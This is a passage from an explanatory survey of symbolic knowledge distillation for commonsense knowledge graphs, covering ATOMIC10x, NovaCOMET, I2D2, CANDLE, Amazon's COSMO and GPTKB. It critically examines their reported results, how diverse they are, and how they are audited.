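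Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform the sources it imitates. Suppose that *k* experts (people or models) supply the training data and share the examples equally. A student that fits the data perfectly learns the average of their distributions:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the student draws its answers at random from this distribution, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score. With one expert, the student's expected score equals the teacher's.

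The student can do better by sampling at a low temperature, which favours the most probable answers. The invented teacher gives "rude" a probability of 0.5, "busy" 0.3 and the false "punctual" 0.2. A student that copies these probabilities is right 80% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5 it is right about 89% of the time, and near zero it always answers "rude". Zhang and colleagues prove that this works even with a single teacher, provided its mistakes are random.

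Lowering the temperature fails when the teacher's most probable answer is wrong. If "punctual" were wrong but had a probability of 0.5, and several correct answers shared the rest, lowering the temperature to zero would reduce the student's accuracy from 50% to 0%.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on records of human chess games. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player in their training data. The third did not outperform the players it learned from, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to less variety in its data. The other two models' improvement came mostly from a small share of positions, as one would expect if weak players make different blunders at critical moments and a majority vote avoids most of them.

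Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a similar test with triples. They invented a knowledge graph full of fictional names, so GPT-2 could not have learned the facts beforehand. They gave simulated experts different corrupted copies of the graph and trained GPT-2 on paragraphs generated from those copies. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, GPT-2 completed over 80% of the triples correctly when it always chose the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

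Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways, besides averaging out random errors, that a student model can outperform the experts it learns from. If experts write mostly about what they know, more of the student's training data on each topic comes from experts who know that topic. A student may also combine facts from two experts to answer a question that neither could answer.

These results apply only loosely to COMET-distil. Ten tails from Curie can all share the same misconception, so they are not equivalent to answers from ten independent experts. Removing duplicates also discarded information about how often Curie gave the same tail for an event, though the student could still learn a majority view from similar events.

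Sampling may account for part of the lead. Curie generated tails with nucleus sampling at 0.9, which picks words with a good deal of randomness. West and colleagues do not give the students' settings. If those settings favored more probable words, they produced some of the 5.1-point lead, and Curie could have made the same gain with them. The test would need to use the same settings for both models to show that the student had better knowledge.

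GPT-2 XL also had some commonsense before it saw the graph, since it scored 45.1% without any training on triples. Zhang and colleagues' theory leaves this out because it assumes the student learns only from the experts' data. A real student can combine its existing knowledge with the teacher's data, and the two models' mistakes may partly cancel out.

The filtered students' results are easier to explain because, through the critic, they benefited from 10,000 human ratings that GPT-3 never had. It would be fairer to compare them with GPT-3 and the critic together. West and colleagues left out this comparison because the critic might reject every tail for some inputs, but they could have avoided this by generating ten tails and keeping the one with the highest score. Both filtered students scored almost nine points below the acceptance rates of their training graphs, so it is far from certain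 that they would have beaten GPT-3 with the critic.

### Style without facts

A student model can also seem to match its teacher when it has learned little beyond the teacher's style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) describes models trained on text from ChatGPT. Human raters liked their fluent, confident and well-organised answers, but these were less factual than ChatGPT's. Training on a broad collection of ChatGPT's answers did not improve the models' scores on a test of factual questions, and sometimes lowered them. Adding more ChatGPT text mainly brought the models' style closer to ChatGPT's.

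COMET-distil is less open to this criticism because its tails are too short to show much style, and the raters judged whether each statement was true rather than which answer they preferred. But part of its improvement over GPT-2 XL without fine-tuning, from 45.1% to 78.4%, must come from learning the task, such as what a tail should look like and that an xNeed tail describes something that happens before the event. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from this and how much from new commonsense.

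### Quality and diversity of the graph

ATOMIC10x has more than ten times as many triples as ATOMIC 2020 for the same relations, so the claim about quantity holds. The claim about quality holds only after the critic has filtered the machine-written triples, because the human triples, which were not filtered, are better than the unfiltered machine-written ones.

In a smaller comparison of sources, West and colleagues filtered the human graph too. Its triples were as good as GPT-3's when they kept the best 40% or 30% of each sample. GPT-3's were better only under stricter filtering, where the samples were very small. The main advantage of the machine-written graph is that far more triples remain after filtering. Keeping 40% of the human graph would leave about 240,000 triples, compared with 2.6 million from ATOMIC10x.

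Diversity is harder to judge because the published word counts do not seem to measure vocabulary. West and colleagues write that ATOMIC10x uses 881,000 unique words and the human graph 109,000. In a later project, *NovaCOMET*, West, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) counted 165,783 different events in ATOMIC10x. These average 5.32 tokens each, or about 882,000 in total, so the 881,000 figure almost certainly counts every word in those events, including repeats.

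The number of different tails is more informative. The table below gives West and colleagues' own tail counts for xReact and xAttr. The other counts are estimates: the total length of the different tails divided by their average length, both given in the first version of the study.

| Relation | Human triples | Machine triples | Different human tails | Different machine tails | Triples per different tail, human | Triples per different tail, machine |
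|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xReact | 62,424 | 1,033,123 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 517 |
| xAttr | 113,096 | 884,318 | 11,000 | 8,000 | 10 | 111 |
| xIntent | 54,839 | 965,921 | 30,000 | 135,000 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| xEffect | 90,868 | 1,054,391 | 55,000 | 185,000 | 1.7 | 5.7 |
| xWant | 109,098 | 730,223 | 69,000 | 152,000 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| HinderedBy | 77,616 | 1,028,092 | 66,000 | 237,000 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
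| xNeed | 100,995 | 760,232 | 64,000 | 231,000 | 1.6 | 3.3 |

The published version of the study lists about 874,000 different machine tails for HinderedBy, but that is evidently the total for all seven relations, because the matching human figure, 290,000, is larger than the number of human HinderedBy triples. Each HinderedBy tail in ATOMIC10x therefore appears about four times on average, not 1.2 times as the published figure implies, and a student model can learn a little from which ones recur.

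For five of the seven relations, the machine graph has two to five times as many different tails as the human one. It has fewer for feelings (xReact) and personal qualities (xAttr), even though it has 17 times as many xReact triples and 8 times as many xAttr triples. Some of the human variety may be only in the wording, since several long phrases can describe the same feeling. The different xReact tails average four words in the human graph and fewer than two in GPT-3's. Still, 2,000 different tails across a million triples is very little variety.

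*NovaCOMET* reports that 13.5% of tails are distinct in ATOMIC10x, compared with 48.3% in the human-written ATOMIC 2020. The ATOMIC 2020 figure covers all 23 of its relations, including those about objects, so the two graphs differ in subject matter. But the human share is also about 48% for the seven relations the graphs have in common, with 290,000 distinct tails among 608,936 triples.

The percentages are biased against the larger graph, because any collection repeats itself more as it grows. Totals favor the larger graph. A fair test would count the different tails in equally large samples from both graphs, but neither paper reports one.

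When West and colleagues removed similarly worded tails for the same event and relation, 68% of ATOMIC10x remained, compared with about 92% of the human graph. They call the machine's share "slightly lower", which understates the gap. The measure also doesn't detect the main weakness of the xReact tails, which is that the same feeling appears under thousands of different events.

Finally, West and colleagues trained one GPT-2 XL model on each graph and measured how well it predicted the other graph. The model trained on the machine-written graph, ATOMIC10x, had a cross-entropy of 9.31 on the human graph, compared with 41.48 for the human-graph model on ATOMIC10x. They take this to mean that ATOMIC10x covers much of the human graph but also contains a lot that the human graph lacks. That may be right, but the higher score could also reflect nonsense in ATOMIC10x, which would be hard to predict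 too. Raters rejected almost a fifth of the unfiltered graph.

### Which graph trains better question-answering models?

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CAR*, compared the two kinds of graph as training data for question answering. They turned triples into multiple-choice questions, trained models on them, and tested the models on five commonsense benchmarks without using the benchmarks' own training data. The head and relation of a triple became the question, and its tail became the correct answer. Two wrong answers (distractors) came from other triples with the same relation whose heads shared no important words with the question.

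The human graph here was the original ATOMIC, not ATOMIC 2020. These are the percentages of correct answers for two language models, RoBERTa-Large and the somewhat larger DeBERTa-v3-Large:

| Benchmark | RoBERTa, ATOMIC10x | RoBERTa, ATOMIC | DeBERTa, ATOMIC10x | DeBERTa, ATOMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI (explaining events) | 70.8 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 76.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (general) | 59.4 | 64.2 | 71.6 | 67.0 |
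| PIQA (physical) | 72.1 | 72.1 | 79.0 | 78.0 |
| SocialIQA (social) | 58.5 | 63.1 | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 58.3 | 59.2 | 71.7 | 76.0 |
| Average | 63.8 | 65.9 | 71.4 | 71.8 |

Both graphs helped a lot. Without either graph, RoBERTa averaged 56.6 and DeBERTa 45.6. But on average, the machine-written graph did no better than a much smaller human-written one.

The human graph had an advantage on SocialIQA, because that benchmark's situations are based on ATOMIC. Without SocialIQA, the two graphs are nearly tied for DeBERTa, at 74.4 for the machine graph and 74.3 for the human one. For RoBERTa, the human graph still leads by 1.4 points.

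The size of the gap is also uncertain because Wang and colleagues give different averages for ATOMIC10x elsewhere in the same paper, 65.7 for RoBERTa and 69.3 for DeBERTa. On those figures, RoBERTa does almost equally well with either graph, and DeBERTa does 2.5 points worse with the machine-written one.

Filtering made hardly any difference. Wang and colleagues tested the whole graph and four versions filtered at different cut-offs for the critic's score, and the averages stayed between 63.1 and 63.8 for RoBERTa and between 70.5 and 71.4 for DeBERTa. DeBERTa did best with no filtering. The same critic had raised COMET-distil's acceptance rate by nine points, so a filter that helps a student write acceptable tails may not help a model choose between answers.

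Wang and colleagues suggest that the machine graph yields false-negative distractors, which are reasonable answers labeled as wrong. Many of GPT-3's tails, such as "happy" or "do it", are vague enough to fit many events. A tail borrowed from another triple as a distractor may therefore be a good answer, and training then teaches the model to reject it. The very small number of distinct xReact tails makes this explanation plausible.

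Their own measurements do not support this explanation of the gap, though. Three experts examined 300 questions from each source and found false negatives in 45.7% of those made from ATOMIC alone. The rate was 42.7% when Wang and colleagues added triples from ATOMIC10x to ATOMIC. The experts did not examine questions made from ATOMIC10x alone, which could have more false negatives.

False negatives seem to affect scores. When Wang and colleagues chose distractors for the ATOMIC questions more carefully, using broader concepts as well as shared words, average scores rose by about 1.5 points. But false negatives affect both graphs about equally, so they can't explain why one does worse.

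Another possibility is that the machine triples are too easy. Wang and colleagues made questions from ATOMIC by replacing details with broader concepts. During training, models answered these less confidently and consistently than questions made from ATOMIC10x. Earlier work had found that training on examples a model predicts with low confidence helps it more with unfamiliar questions. This explanation fits GPT-3's tendency to generate typical inferences, but Wang and colleagues did not test it separately from the other differences between the graphs.

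They conclude that triples from ATOMIC10x mostly fail to improve question answering, even when added to the human-written graph, ATOMIC, though their results are slightly more favorable than that. Adding the machine triples to ATOMIC raised RoBERTa's average by 0.5 to 1.1 points at all five cut-offs they tried. It raised DeBERTa's by 0.3 to 0.6 points at four of the cut-offs and lowered it by 0.4 at the strictest.

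## What changes with open relations, a weaker teacher or other kinds of knowledge?

ATOMIC10x has seven fixed relations, covers everyday events and was generated by GPT-3, a large commercial model. Later projects changed each of these choices. Replacing the relations with questions made the knowledge more varied, and a good critic made it possible to replace GPT-3 with a small model. Amazon applied the same approach to shopping and used the result on its search page.

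### Questions instead of relations

With fixed relations, every event gets the same questions, even ones that don't fit it, and a student trained on seven relations can answer only those seven kinds of question. In *NovaCOMET*, West and colleagues replaced the triple with a context (a situation), a query (a question about it in ordinary English) and an inference (the answer). The triple (X buys a lottery ticket, xWant, to win) would keep its head and tail, but a query such as "What does X want?" would replace xWant.

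A later version of GPT-3 wrote the contexts from 21 prompts, for $39.56. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, then wrote ten queries and inferences for each context, for $337.16. Its prompts contained between one and ten worked examples, chosen at random and shuffled, so the output would not depend too much on any fixed set. Half of the inferences have no query, so the student can learn to make inferences when the user has no particular question.

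The resulting graph, NovATOMIC, has about 2.2 million entries. It cost roughly 400 dollars, excluding the human labels. That is less than 0.02 cents per entry, about a fifth of the price of a triple in ATOMIC10x.

About 93% of the inferences are distinct, compared with 13.5% of the tails in ATOMIC10x. Some of this variety is only in the wording, since any rephrased answer counts as new. The gap is smaller for distinct three-word sequences, at 30% to 21%. The open format also allows pointless questions. "What time is it?" and "What is the weather like?" are among the most common, and commonsense can rarely answer either.

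NovaCOMET, the student trained on NovATOMIC, learns to fill in any part of an entry, whereas COMET learned only to complete tails. It starts from T5, a language model with about 11 billion parameters. For each training example, a program picks one, two or all three fields, with every combination equally likely. In each chosen field it hides either the whole text or a random stretch of it, with equal probability. In one example the inference is "Hamilton", and the model has to supply "Broadway" in "Consider the list of … shows" and "most popular" in "What is the … show?"

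This field masking lets a user leave a blank for whatever they want the model to fill in. For instance, to get the missing middle of a story, they enter the first event followed by a blank as the context, "What happens next?" as the query, and the last event as the inference.

### Three ways to use the plausibility labels

Workers labelled 20,000 entries for plausibility, with one worker for each. Most of the entries came from NovATOMIC, and 4,000 came from the two older graphs. When three workers each rated a set of 200, Fleiss' kappa was 0.317, lower than the 0.408 for ATOMIC10x. West and colleagues trained a critic on the labels and compared three ways of using it:

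- The basic model ignores the critic and trains on all of NovATOMIC.
- The filtered model trains only on entries that the critic considers at least 99% likely to be plausible. More than half of them pass.
- The conditioned model trains on every entry with the critic's score attached as an extra input. A user can then ask for an inference with a score of 2 (sometimes or likely true) or 3 (always or often true). Weak entries stay in the training data, where they show the model what a low score means.

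People rated 100 answers from each model on each of four tasks. The table gives the scores out of 100. Flan-T5 is a version of T5 of the same size that Google trained to follow instructions on many kinds of task.

| Model | Filling a gap in a story | Inferences about a dialogue | Explaining events | Completing ATOMIC 2020 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 65.7 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 75.7 |
| NovaCOMET, basic | 81.4 | 86.4 | 92.8 | 84.7 |
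| NovaCOMET, filtered | 82.7 | 86.4 | 91.6 | 84.8 |
| NovaCOMET, conditioned on 2 | 79.7 | 87.4 | 91.6 | 86.1 |
| NovaCOMET, conditioned on 3 | 78.7 | 86.9 | 91.8 | 85.9 |

Every version of NovaCOMET beat Flan-T5 on every task, but the plausibility labels added little. The basic model did best at explaining events and beat both conditioned versions on the story task. With only 100 answers per model, most of the differences between versions could be due to chance. Filtering helped the student much more in the 2021 study, probably because the teachers in that study made more mistakes.

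NovaCOMET's lead over Flan-T5 does not show how much the open questions helped, because NovaCOMET also benefited from text from much stronger models, and West and colleagues did not train a version on the same knowledge with fixed relations.

They also tested the critic alone on nine multiple-choice commonsense tests, where it beat Flan-T5 on eight. But Flan-T5 does much better when the questions are rephrased as statements for it to accept or reject. On WinoGrande, its score rises from 72.9% to 84.7%, above the critic's 79.6%. With this rephrasing, Flan-T5 beats the critic on four of the seven tests with results.

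In *From Symbolic to Natural-Language Relations*, Han and Lai (2026) make a general case for describing relations in plain language. A label such as "friend" doesn't show how close two people are or what they owe each other. Finer labels don't solve the problem, because some relationships fall between categories. Fixed labels suited older programs, which turned each relation into numbers. Language models work with text, so researchers often convert triples back into sentences before putting them in a prompt.

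However, a large graph does not fit in a prompt, and fixed labels make it easier to find the relevant part. Han and Lai therefore recommend keeping a few general labels and attaching a written description to each link. They report no experiments, but NovATOMIC illustrates why some labels are worth keeping. It has more than 820,000 different queries, so there is no simple way to find everything it contains on a topic such as what people need before they act. West and colleagues had to group queries by hand even to summarise the 100 most common ones.

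### A small model as its own teacher

*I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that had been the student in the 2021 study, as both teacher and student. The model generates statements, trains on the best of them and then generates more.

The statements are generics, general truths that allow exceptions, such as "birds can fly". On its own, GPT-2 XL is bad at writing them. One attempt begins "Board games can be placed in one of three categories: Board Games". The procedure has four steps.

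1. A program builds 1.6 million prompts from 39,000 concepts and goals, such as "bicycle" and "get better at chess". Many start with a word like "generally" or "typically", which steers the model away from telling a story.
2. GPT-2 XL completes each prompt ten times under constraints on its wording.
3. A critic removes false and garbled statements. Like the original critic, it is a RoBERTa-Large classifier, here trained on about 12,000 statements that people had labelled.
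4. GPT-2 XL trains on the statements that remain, and the procedure returns to the second step.

The constraints keep the statements short. A completion may contain at most one function word (such as "in" or "of") and no connectives (such as "although"), and it may not repeat the concept or the phrase from the prompt. The program looks for the completion *y* of a prompt *x* that maximises

$$P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{c} \bigl(1 - c(y)\bigr)$$

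where *c*(*y*) is 1 if the completion satisfies constraint *c* and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, beam search finds an approximate answer. A constraint can also require a word. Requiring "credit card" in a statement about hotels, for example, produces knowledge that links the two.

Before filtering, 45% of GPT-2 XL's statements were accurate initially, 58% after it trained on its own best output, and 62% after it did so again. With a perfect critic, the number of statements generated for each accurate one would fall from 2.2 to 1.6. The second round of training added much less than the first, and Bhagavatula and colleagues expect further rounds to add even less.

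People judged more than 90% of a sample of *I2D2*'s filtered statements valid, compared with 82% for a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. But no critic had filtered GPT-3's statements, and without a critic the figure for GPT-2 XL is 62%. Bhagavatula and colleagues also compared how well each system could rank its own statements, and *I2D2* had an average precision of 0.92 against GPT-3's 0.82. Again, only *I2D2* had a trained critic, while GPT-3's statements were ranked by the probability GPT-3 gave them, which the 2021 study had already found to be a poor filter. The experiment shows that a small model with a critic can beat a large one without a critic, but not that the small model is as good a teacher.

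Training partly made up for GPT-2 XL's smaller size. On the same test prompts, the original Davinci scored 53.3%, lower than GPT-2 XL did after one round of training on its own output.

*I2D2* also relied partly on GPT-3. Existing resources supplied about 10,000 noun phrases as concepts, and GPT-3 helped extend the list to 26,000 and suggested which concepts go together. Generation with the small teacher was also slow, taking three minutes per batch of 32 statements on one graphics card, mainly because of the constraints. At that speed, the 16 million statements in a single round would take about 25,000 hours, or nearly three years, on one card.

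Bhagavatula and colleagues measured variety with a method that ecologists use to count animals. They drew two samples of statements and counted how many in the second closely resembled one in the first. Fewer matches give a higher estimate of the number of different statements. By this estimate, their collection has at least three times as many different statements per concept as GenericsKB, an older collection extracted from text.

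### Abstracting events and making them concrete again

*CANDLE* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) expanded the original ATOMIC by generalizing events to concepts and then finding new examples of those concepts. The event "PersonX enjoys exercising in the gym" is one case of a healthy lifestyle, and going on a balanced diet is another. The new event has the same relation and tail as the old one, so if the original triple links exercising in the gym to feeling healthy, the new triple links going on a balanced diet to feeling healthy.

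The inherited tail can also be wrong. If the original tail had been "has sore muscles", it would not fit the diet. Wang and colleagues therefore apply a critic after each step. Both critics came from earlier projects, so they needed no new human labels.

Each direction had a different teacher. In a trial with 1,000 events, 98% of ChatGPT's abstractions were plausible, compared with 81% for the smallest Llama 2 model, so ChatGPT did the abstracting. It produced 6.18 million abstract triples, about 20 for each of the 310,000 starting triples. ChatGPT and Llama 2 did about equally well at making abstractions concrete, so the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did that part because it was cheaper.

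Four experts rated samples of 3,000 triples of each kind. A triple counted as accepted only if all four found it plausible.

| Critic's cut-off | Abstract triples kept | Accepted | Concrete triples kept | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.18 million | 82.6% | 6.18 million | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.00 million | 88.1% | 4.18 million | 84.4% |
| 0.7 | 3.27 million | 93.5% | 3.10 million | 89.1% |
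| 0.9 | 2.14 million | 97.2% | 2.21 million | 94.5% |

The strictest cut-off keeps about a third of the abstract triples but only a quarter of the different concepts, so it favours common ones.

Wang and colleagues then trained students first on the concrete triples and then on ATOMIC 2020. Experts accepted 79.5% of the tails from a Llama 2 student with 7 billion parameters, compared with 76.5% when ATOMIC10x replaced the concrete triples. For GPT-2 XL, the figures were 78.5% and 77.5%. Each figure is based on 200 tails, so the differences are six tails for Llama 2 and two for GPT-2 XL.

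The question-answering results are more interesting, because ATOMIC10x had helped so little with question answering in the same group's earlier study, *CAR*. Wang and colleagues trained a T5 model on questions made from ATOMIC, then tried adding an equal number of triples from other sources. Its average on the five benchmarks was 66.9% with ATOMIC alone, 66.1% with triples from ATOMIC10x and 69.4% with the new ones. Some machine-written triples can evidently help with these tests, and Wang and colleagues credit the gain to new events and objects that other graphs lack.

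The procedure can take its own concrete triples as input, so it could in principle expand a graph indefinitely. Wang and colleagues ran it in full only once. In a second round on a sample of 10,000 triples, the acceptance rates before filtering were higher than in the first, at 92.3% and 85.5%. But 42% of the abstractions and 56% of the concrete results repeated ones from the first round, so each further round would probably add less.

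### Shopping intentions at Amazon

People also leave the obvious unsaid when they shop. A customer who searches for shoes for pregnant women and buys a slip-resistant pair does not explain the connection. *COSMO* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon built a graph of the reasons behind such purchases, extending an earlier project, *FolkScope* (2022), from two product categories to 18.

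Amazon began with about 5 million pairs from its records. In 1.9 million, a customer searched for something and then bought a product, and in 3.1 million, a customer bought two products together. Two open models from Meta, with 30 billion and 175 billion parameters, generated possible reasons for these purchases. Amazon ran the models on its own machines because privacy rules kept it from sending customer data to ChatGPT or GPT-4.

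Yu and colleagues started with four relations, including "used for" and "capable of", then looked for frequent patterns in what the models wrote. This gave them 15 relations, such as what event a product is for and which part of the body it goes on.

Simple rules removed incomplete sentences, near-copies of the search and empty reasons such as "used for the same reason". Human annotators then judged whether 30,000 of the remaining reasons, half for each kind of pair, were complete, relevant, informative, plausible and typical. Unlike the acceptance rate for ATOMIC10x, the last criterion separates what is typical from what is only true. For example, an Apple Watch tells the time, but that is not the typical reason for buying one.

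For searches, 44.3% of the reasons were plausible and 35.0% typical. For products bought together, the figures were 14.5% and 9.0%, because the models tended to explain one product and ignore the other. Classifiers trained on these judgements scored all the reasons and kept those with a plausibility above 0.5. The finished graph has 6.3 million nodes and almost 30 million links. About five-sixths of the links are for products bought together, where fewer reasons were plausible, so the graph's quality depends heavily on the classifiers. Yu and colleagues do not report what share of the finished links people would accept.

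The students were Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They learned to write reasons only from those that annotators had marked as typical, which would be about 6,600 on these percentages, whereas COMET-distil trained on the whole graph. They also learned to judge reasons and to predict which products go together. Amazon stores a student's answers to common searches in advance and updates them daily, because generating them while a customer waits would be too slow. The system therefore can't keep up with events such as flash sales.

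Yu and colleagues first tested whether the generated reasons help a program judge how well a product matches a search. On a public dataset, the reasons raised the program's score from 57.5 to 73.5 out of 100. On Amazon's own data from four countries, they raised it by 1 to 3 points.

The test with customers covered about 10% of Amazon's US traffic over several months. Some customers saw suggestions from the graph that helped them narrow their search, such as types of air mattress for someone who had typed "camping". Sales rose by 0.7% and use of the navigation feature by 8%. Amazon puts the extra sales at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. This is unusually direct evidence that such knowledge is useful, because the test measured what people did rather than how they rated statements. But it measured the feature as a whole, so suggestions from a simpler source might have produced some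 of the same gain.

A later system for online shops, *E-CARE* (2025), aims to avoid the cost of human labels and fine-tuning. It stores a language model's reasoning patterns in a graph, so each search needs only one pass through a model. It increased the share of relevant products among the top five results by up to 12.1%.

### Current models as sources of commonsense

Language models now have far more commonsense knowledge than GPT-3 had. In *CommonWhy*, Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) cite near-perfect scores on tests of general commonsense, and they relied on this ability to build a new test. They gave GPT-5.1 some general rules, for example that a person does not need a visa to visit a museum in their own country, and asked it for more. Two people then checked each new rule, and the team kept only those that both considered valid. This is symbolic knowledge distillation without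 training a student model, though Toroghi and colleagues do not report how many rules failed the check.

They turned the rules into 15,000 questions about real people, places and events, such as why a particular German politician would not need a visa to attend the 2024 Champions League final. Models did much worse on these questions. OpenAI's o3 answered about 68% correctly, GPT-5.1 between 57% and 60%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 41%. Stronger models have appeared since, so these scores understate what the best models can now do.

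The scores may also be too low because an answer counted as correct only if it matched a list of reasons that two annotators had both found. A model that gave a different good reason would get no credit. o3 did almost as well on little-known subjects as on famous ones, so obscure facts were not the main obstacle. In any case, a graph about PersonX needs only the general kind of knowledge, which the models handle best.

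If small models have also learned most of this by now, training them on a commonsense dataset might help little. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a 2026 study by training 11 models on 83,184 machine-written commonsense sentences. Each sentence combines a few given words, such as "dog", "throw" and "frisbee", into a plausible scene. The table shows how three of the models did on new sets of words. The score combines how often a model used all the words with how often GPT-4o rated its sentence at least as good as a human one.

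| Model | No extra training | Trained on human-written sentences | Trained on machine-written sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 16.1 | 27.2 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 43.4 | 35.8 | 49.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 27.7 | 38.5 | 52.5 |

The machine-written sentences were better training data for all three models, and even the largest improved. But some of the gain comes from learning the task. Without training, the Llama model wrote long sentences that left out some of the words, and GPT-4o had instructions to prefer short ones.

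Other tasks better show what the Llama model learned about everyday life. Its win-or-tie rate against human writers rose from 75.3% to 78.9% for explaining why a statement is absurd, and from 54.6% to 61.1% for filling a gap in a story. On three multiple-choice tests of commonsense, its average barely changed, from 63.8% to 63.7%. The extra training seems to have made the model better at expressing commonsense without teaching it much new.

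## What can be inspected in the graph, and does it show what the teacher knows?

Anyone with a text editor can search ATOMIC10x for a word, count how often it occurs and delete the triples that contain it. In ordinary distillation, researchers can search the text their student trains on, but the teacher adds logits, a set of numbers for every token. Stored logits are much harder to inspect, because a single false belief may be spread over thousands of these numbers.

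In *NovaCOMET*, West and colleagues give the ability to inspect knowledge as a central reason for writing it out as text. Their teachers were closed commercial models, so if ChatGPT does well on a commonsense test, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether its training data included the test questions. NovATOMIC is public, so anyone can search its 2.2 million entries for test questions before trusting NovaCOMET's scores.

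The paper's main text does not report such a search, and finding no matches would only rule out direct copying, because ChatGPT could have memorised a test question and paraphrased it. NovaCOMET also started from T5, which had already been trained on a large collection of web text.

Counting can reveal faults that are hard to notice by reading, such as the same few feelings recurring throughout the xReact triples. Deleting triples is just as easy, but it helps only students trained afterwards, because an existing student keeps what it learned from the deleted triples.

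### What a sample of 100 triples can show

Researchers can search the graph for specific content when they know what to look for. To check for harmful content in general, West and colleagues read 100 generated examples. One contained adult content, and they judged none of the others significantly harmful. They concluded that the potential for harm was very low, because their prompts kept GPT-3 to simple everyday situations.

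A sample of 100 is too small to support that for a graph of 6.46 million triples. If the sample was random, the highest plausible rate *p* of such content is the one at which finding no more than one example would be a 2.5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{100} + 100\,p\,(1-p)^{99} = 0.025$$

This gives a highest plausible rate of 5.4%. The lowest plausible rate, at which there would be a 2.5% chance of finding at least one example, is about 0.03%. With 95% confidence, the graph has between about 1,600 and 350,000 triples with adult content.

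Detecting rare problems requires reading far more triples. The table gives the number of random triples someone would have to read, without finding a bad one, to be 95% confident that the true rate of bad triples is lower than the rate shown.

| Rate to rule out | Bad triples in ATOMIC10x at that rate | Triples to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 65,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 65 | 300,000 |

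Reading 300,000 triples at five seconds each would take one person about ten working weeks, and reading the whole graph would take more than four years. A sensible audit would use word searches to find the obvious content and a random sample of a few thousand triples to look for the rest.

### Bias in commonsense graphs

Stereotypes are harder to find than adult content because each triple may look harmless, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many of them. Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) made such comparisons in *Lawyers are Dishonest?* for ConceptNet, the older graph that supplied part of ATOMIC 2020, and found severe disparities in how it describes different groups of people. ConceptNet comes mostly from human contributors, so graphs written mostly by people can be biased too.

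West and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge in NovATOMIC may not represent all cultures, and that the student could amplify biased inferences that get past the critic. They do not measure either effect. They also point out that answers on the usual commonsense tests are scored against certain fixed perspectives as if these were the truth, so a good score may reflect agreement among only part of the population.

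The names in ATOMIC10x's prompts were mostly gender-neutral, which probably kept some stereotypes out of the graph. But it also means we can't tell from the graph whether GPT-3 would have described Maria and John differently for making someone wait, so GPT-3 could have this bias even if the graph contains few stereotypes.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Researchers were extracting readable descriptions from neural networks long before language models could write. In the 1990s, Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik developed TREPAN, a program that turns a trained network into a decision tree, a series of questions leading to an answer. TREPAN runs examples through the network, including some it generates, and builds a tree to match the network's answers.

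Craven and Shavlik judged the tree partly by its fidelity, the share of new examples on which the tree and the network agree, whether or not the network is right. Suppose a network classifies 100 patients as ill or healthy and gets 90 right. A tree that copies every answer has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy. Correcting all ten mistakes would raise the tree's accuracy to 100% but lower its fidelity to 90%. A doctor would prefer the corrected tree, but anyone investigating the network needs the one that reproduces its mistakes.

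Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton combined this idea with ordinary distillation in 2017. They trained a kind of decision tree on the soft targets of a network that recognised handwritten digits. A person could follow the tree's decisions step by step, although the soft targets were still unreadable. Ordinary distillation can therefore produce something readable if the student is simple enough.

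West and colleagues measured the share of triples that people accepted, which is roughly the graph's accuracy. They did not test how well the graph represents GPT-3. Each unfiltered triple records something GPT-3 generated, but the graph omits how often GPT-3 generated it and what GPT-3 would have generated from a different prompt.

Filtering makes the graph more accurate but less faithful to what the teacher generates. People reject 18.7% of GPT-3's triples before filtering and 2.7% after the strictest filtering, so someone who had only the most strictly filtered graph would underestimate how often GPT-3 generates triples that people reject. This is harmless if the aim is to train a good student, but anyone studying the teacher should use the unfiltered triples.

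Fidelity is also harder to define for a language model than for a classifier. Craven and Shavlik could compare answers on a fixed kind of input with a few possible outputs, but a language model can accept and produce any text. A practical test would be to sample new tails from the teacher and count how many are already in the graph. This can no longer be done for ATOMIC10x because its teachers are unavailable.

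### Asking a model for everything it knows

The best measurements of how well a graph represents its teacher come from GPTKB, a project on encyclopaedic facts. It aims to write out as much of a model's factual knowledge as possible so that people can study the model, and it doesn't train a student.

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) start with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and ask the model for everything it knows about him, as triples. The model then picks out the named entities among the tails, such as MIT, and each of these becomes a new subject. Alan Turing appears after two steps and Kyoto after three. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 or more triples for a famous subject and 5 or 10 for an obscure one, because without this guidance the model gave about the same number for every subject.

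*GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the process with a stronger model. Version 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a description, so that Munich the city and *Munich* the film stay separate.

| | First version | Version 1.5 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1 | mostly GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
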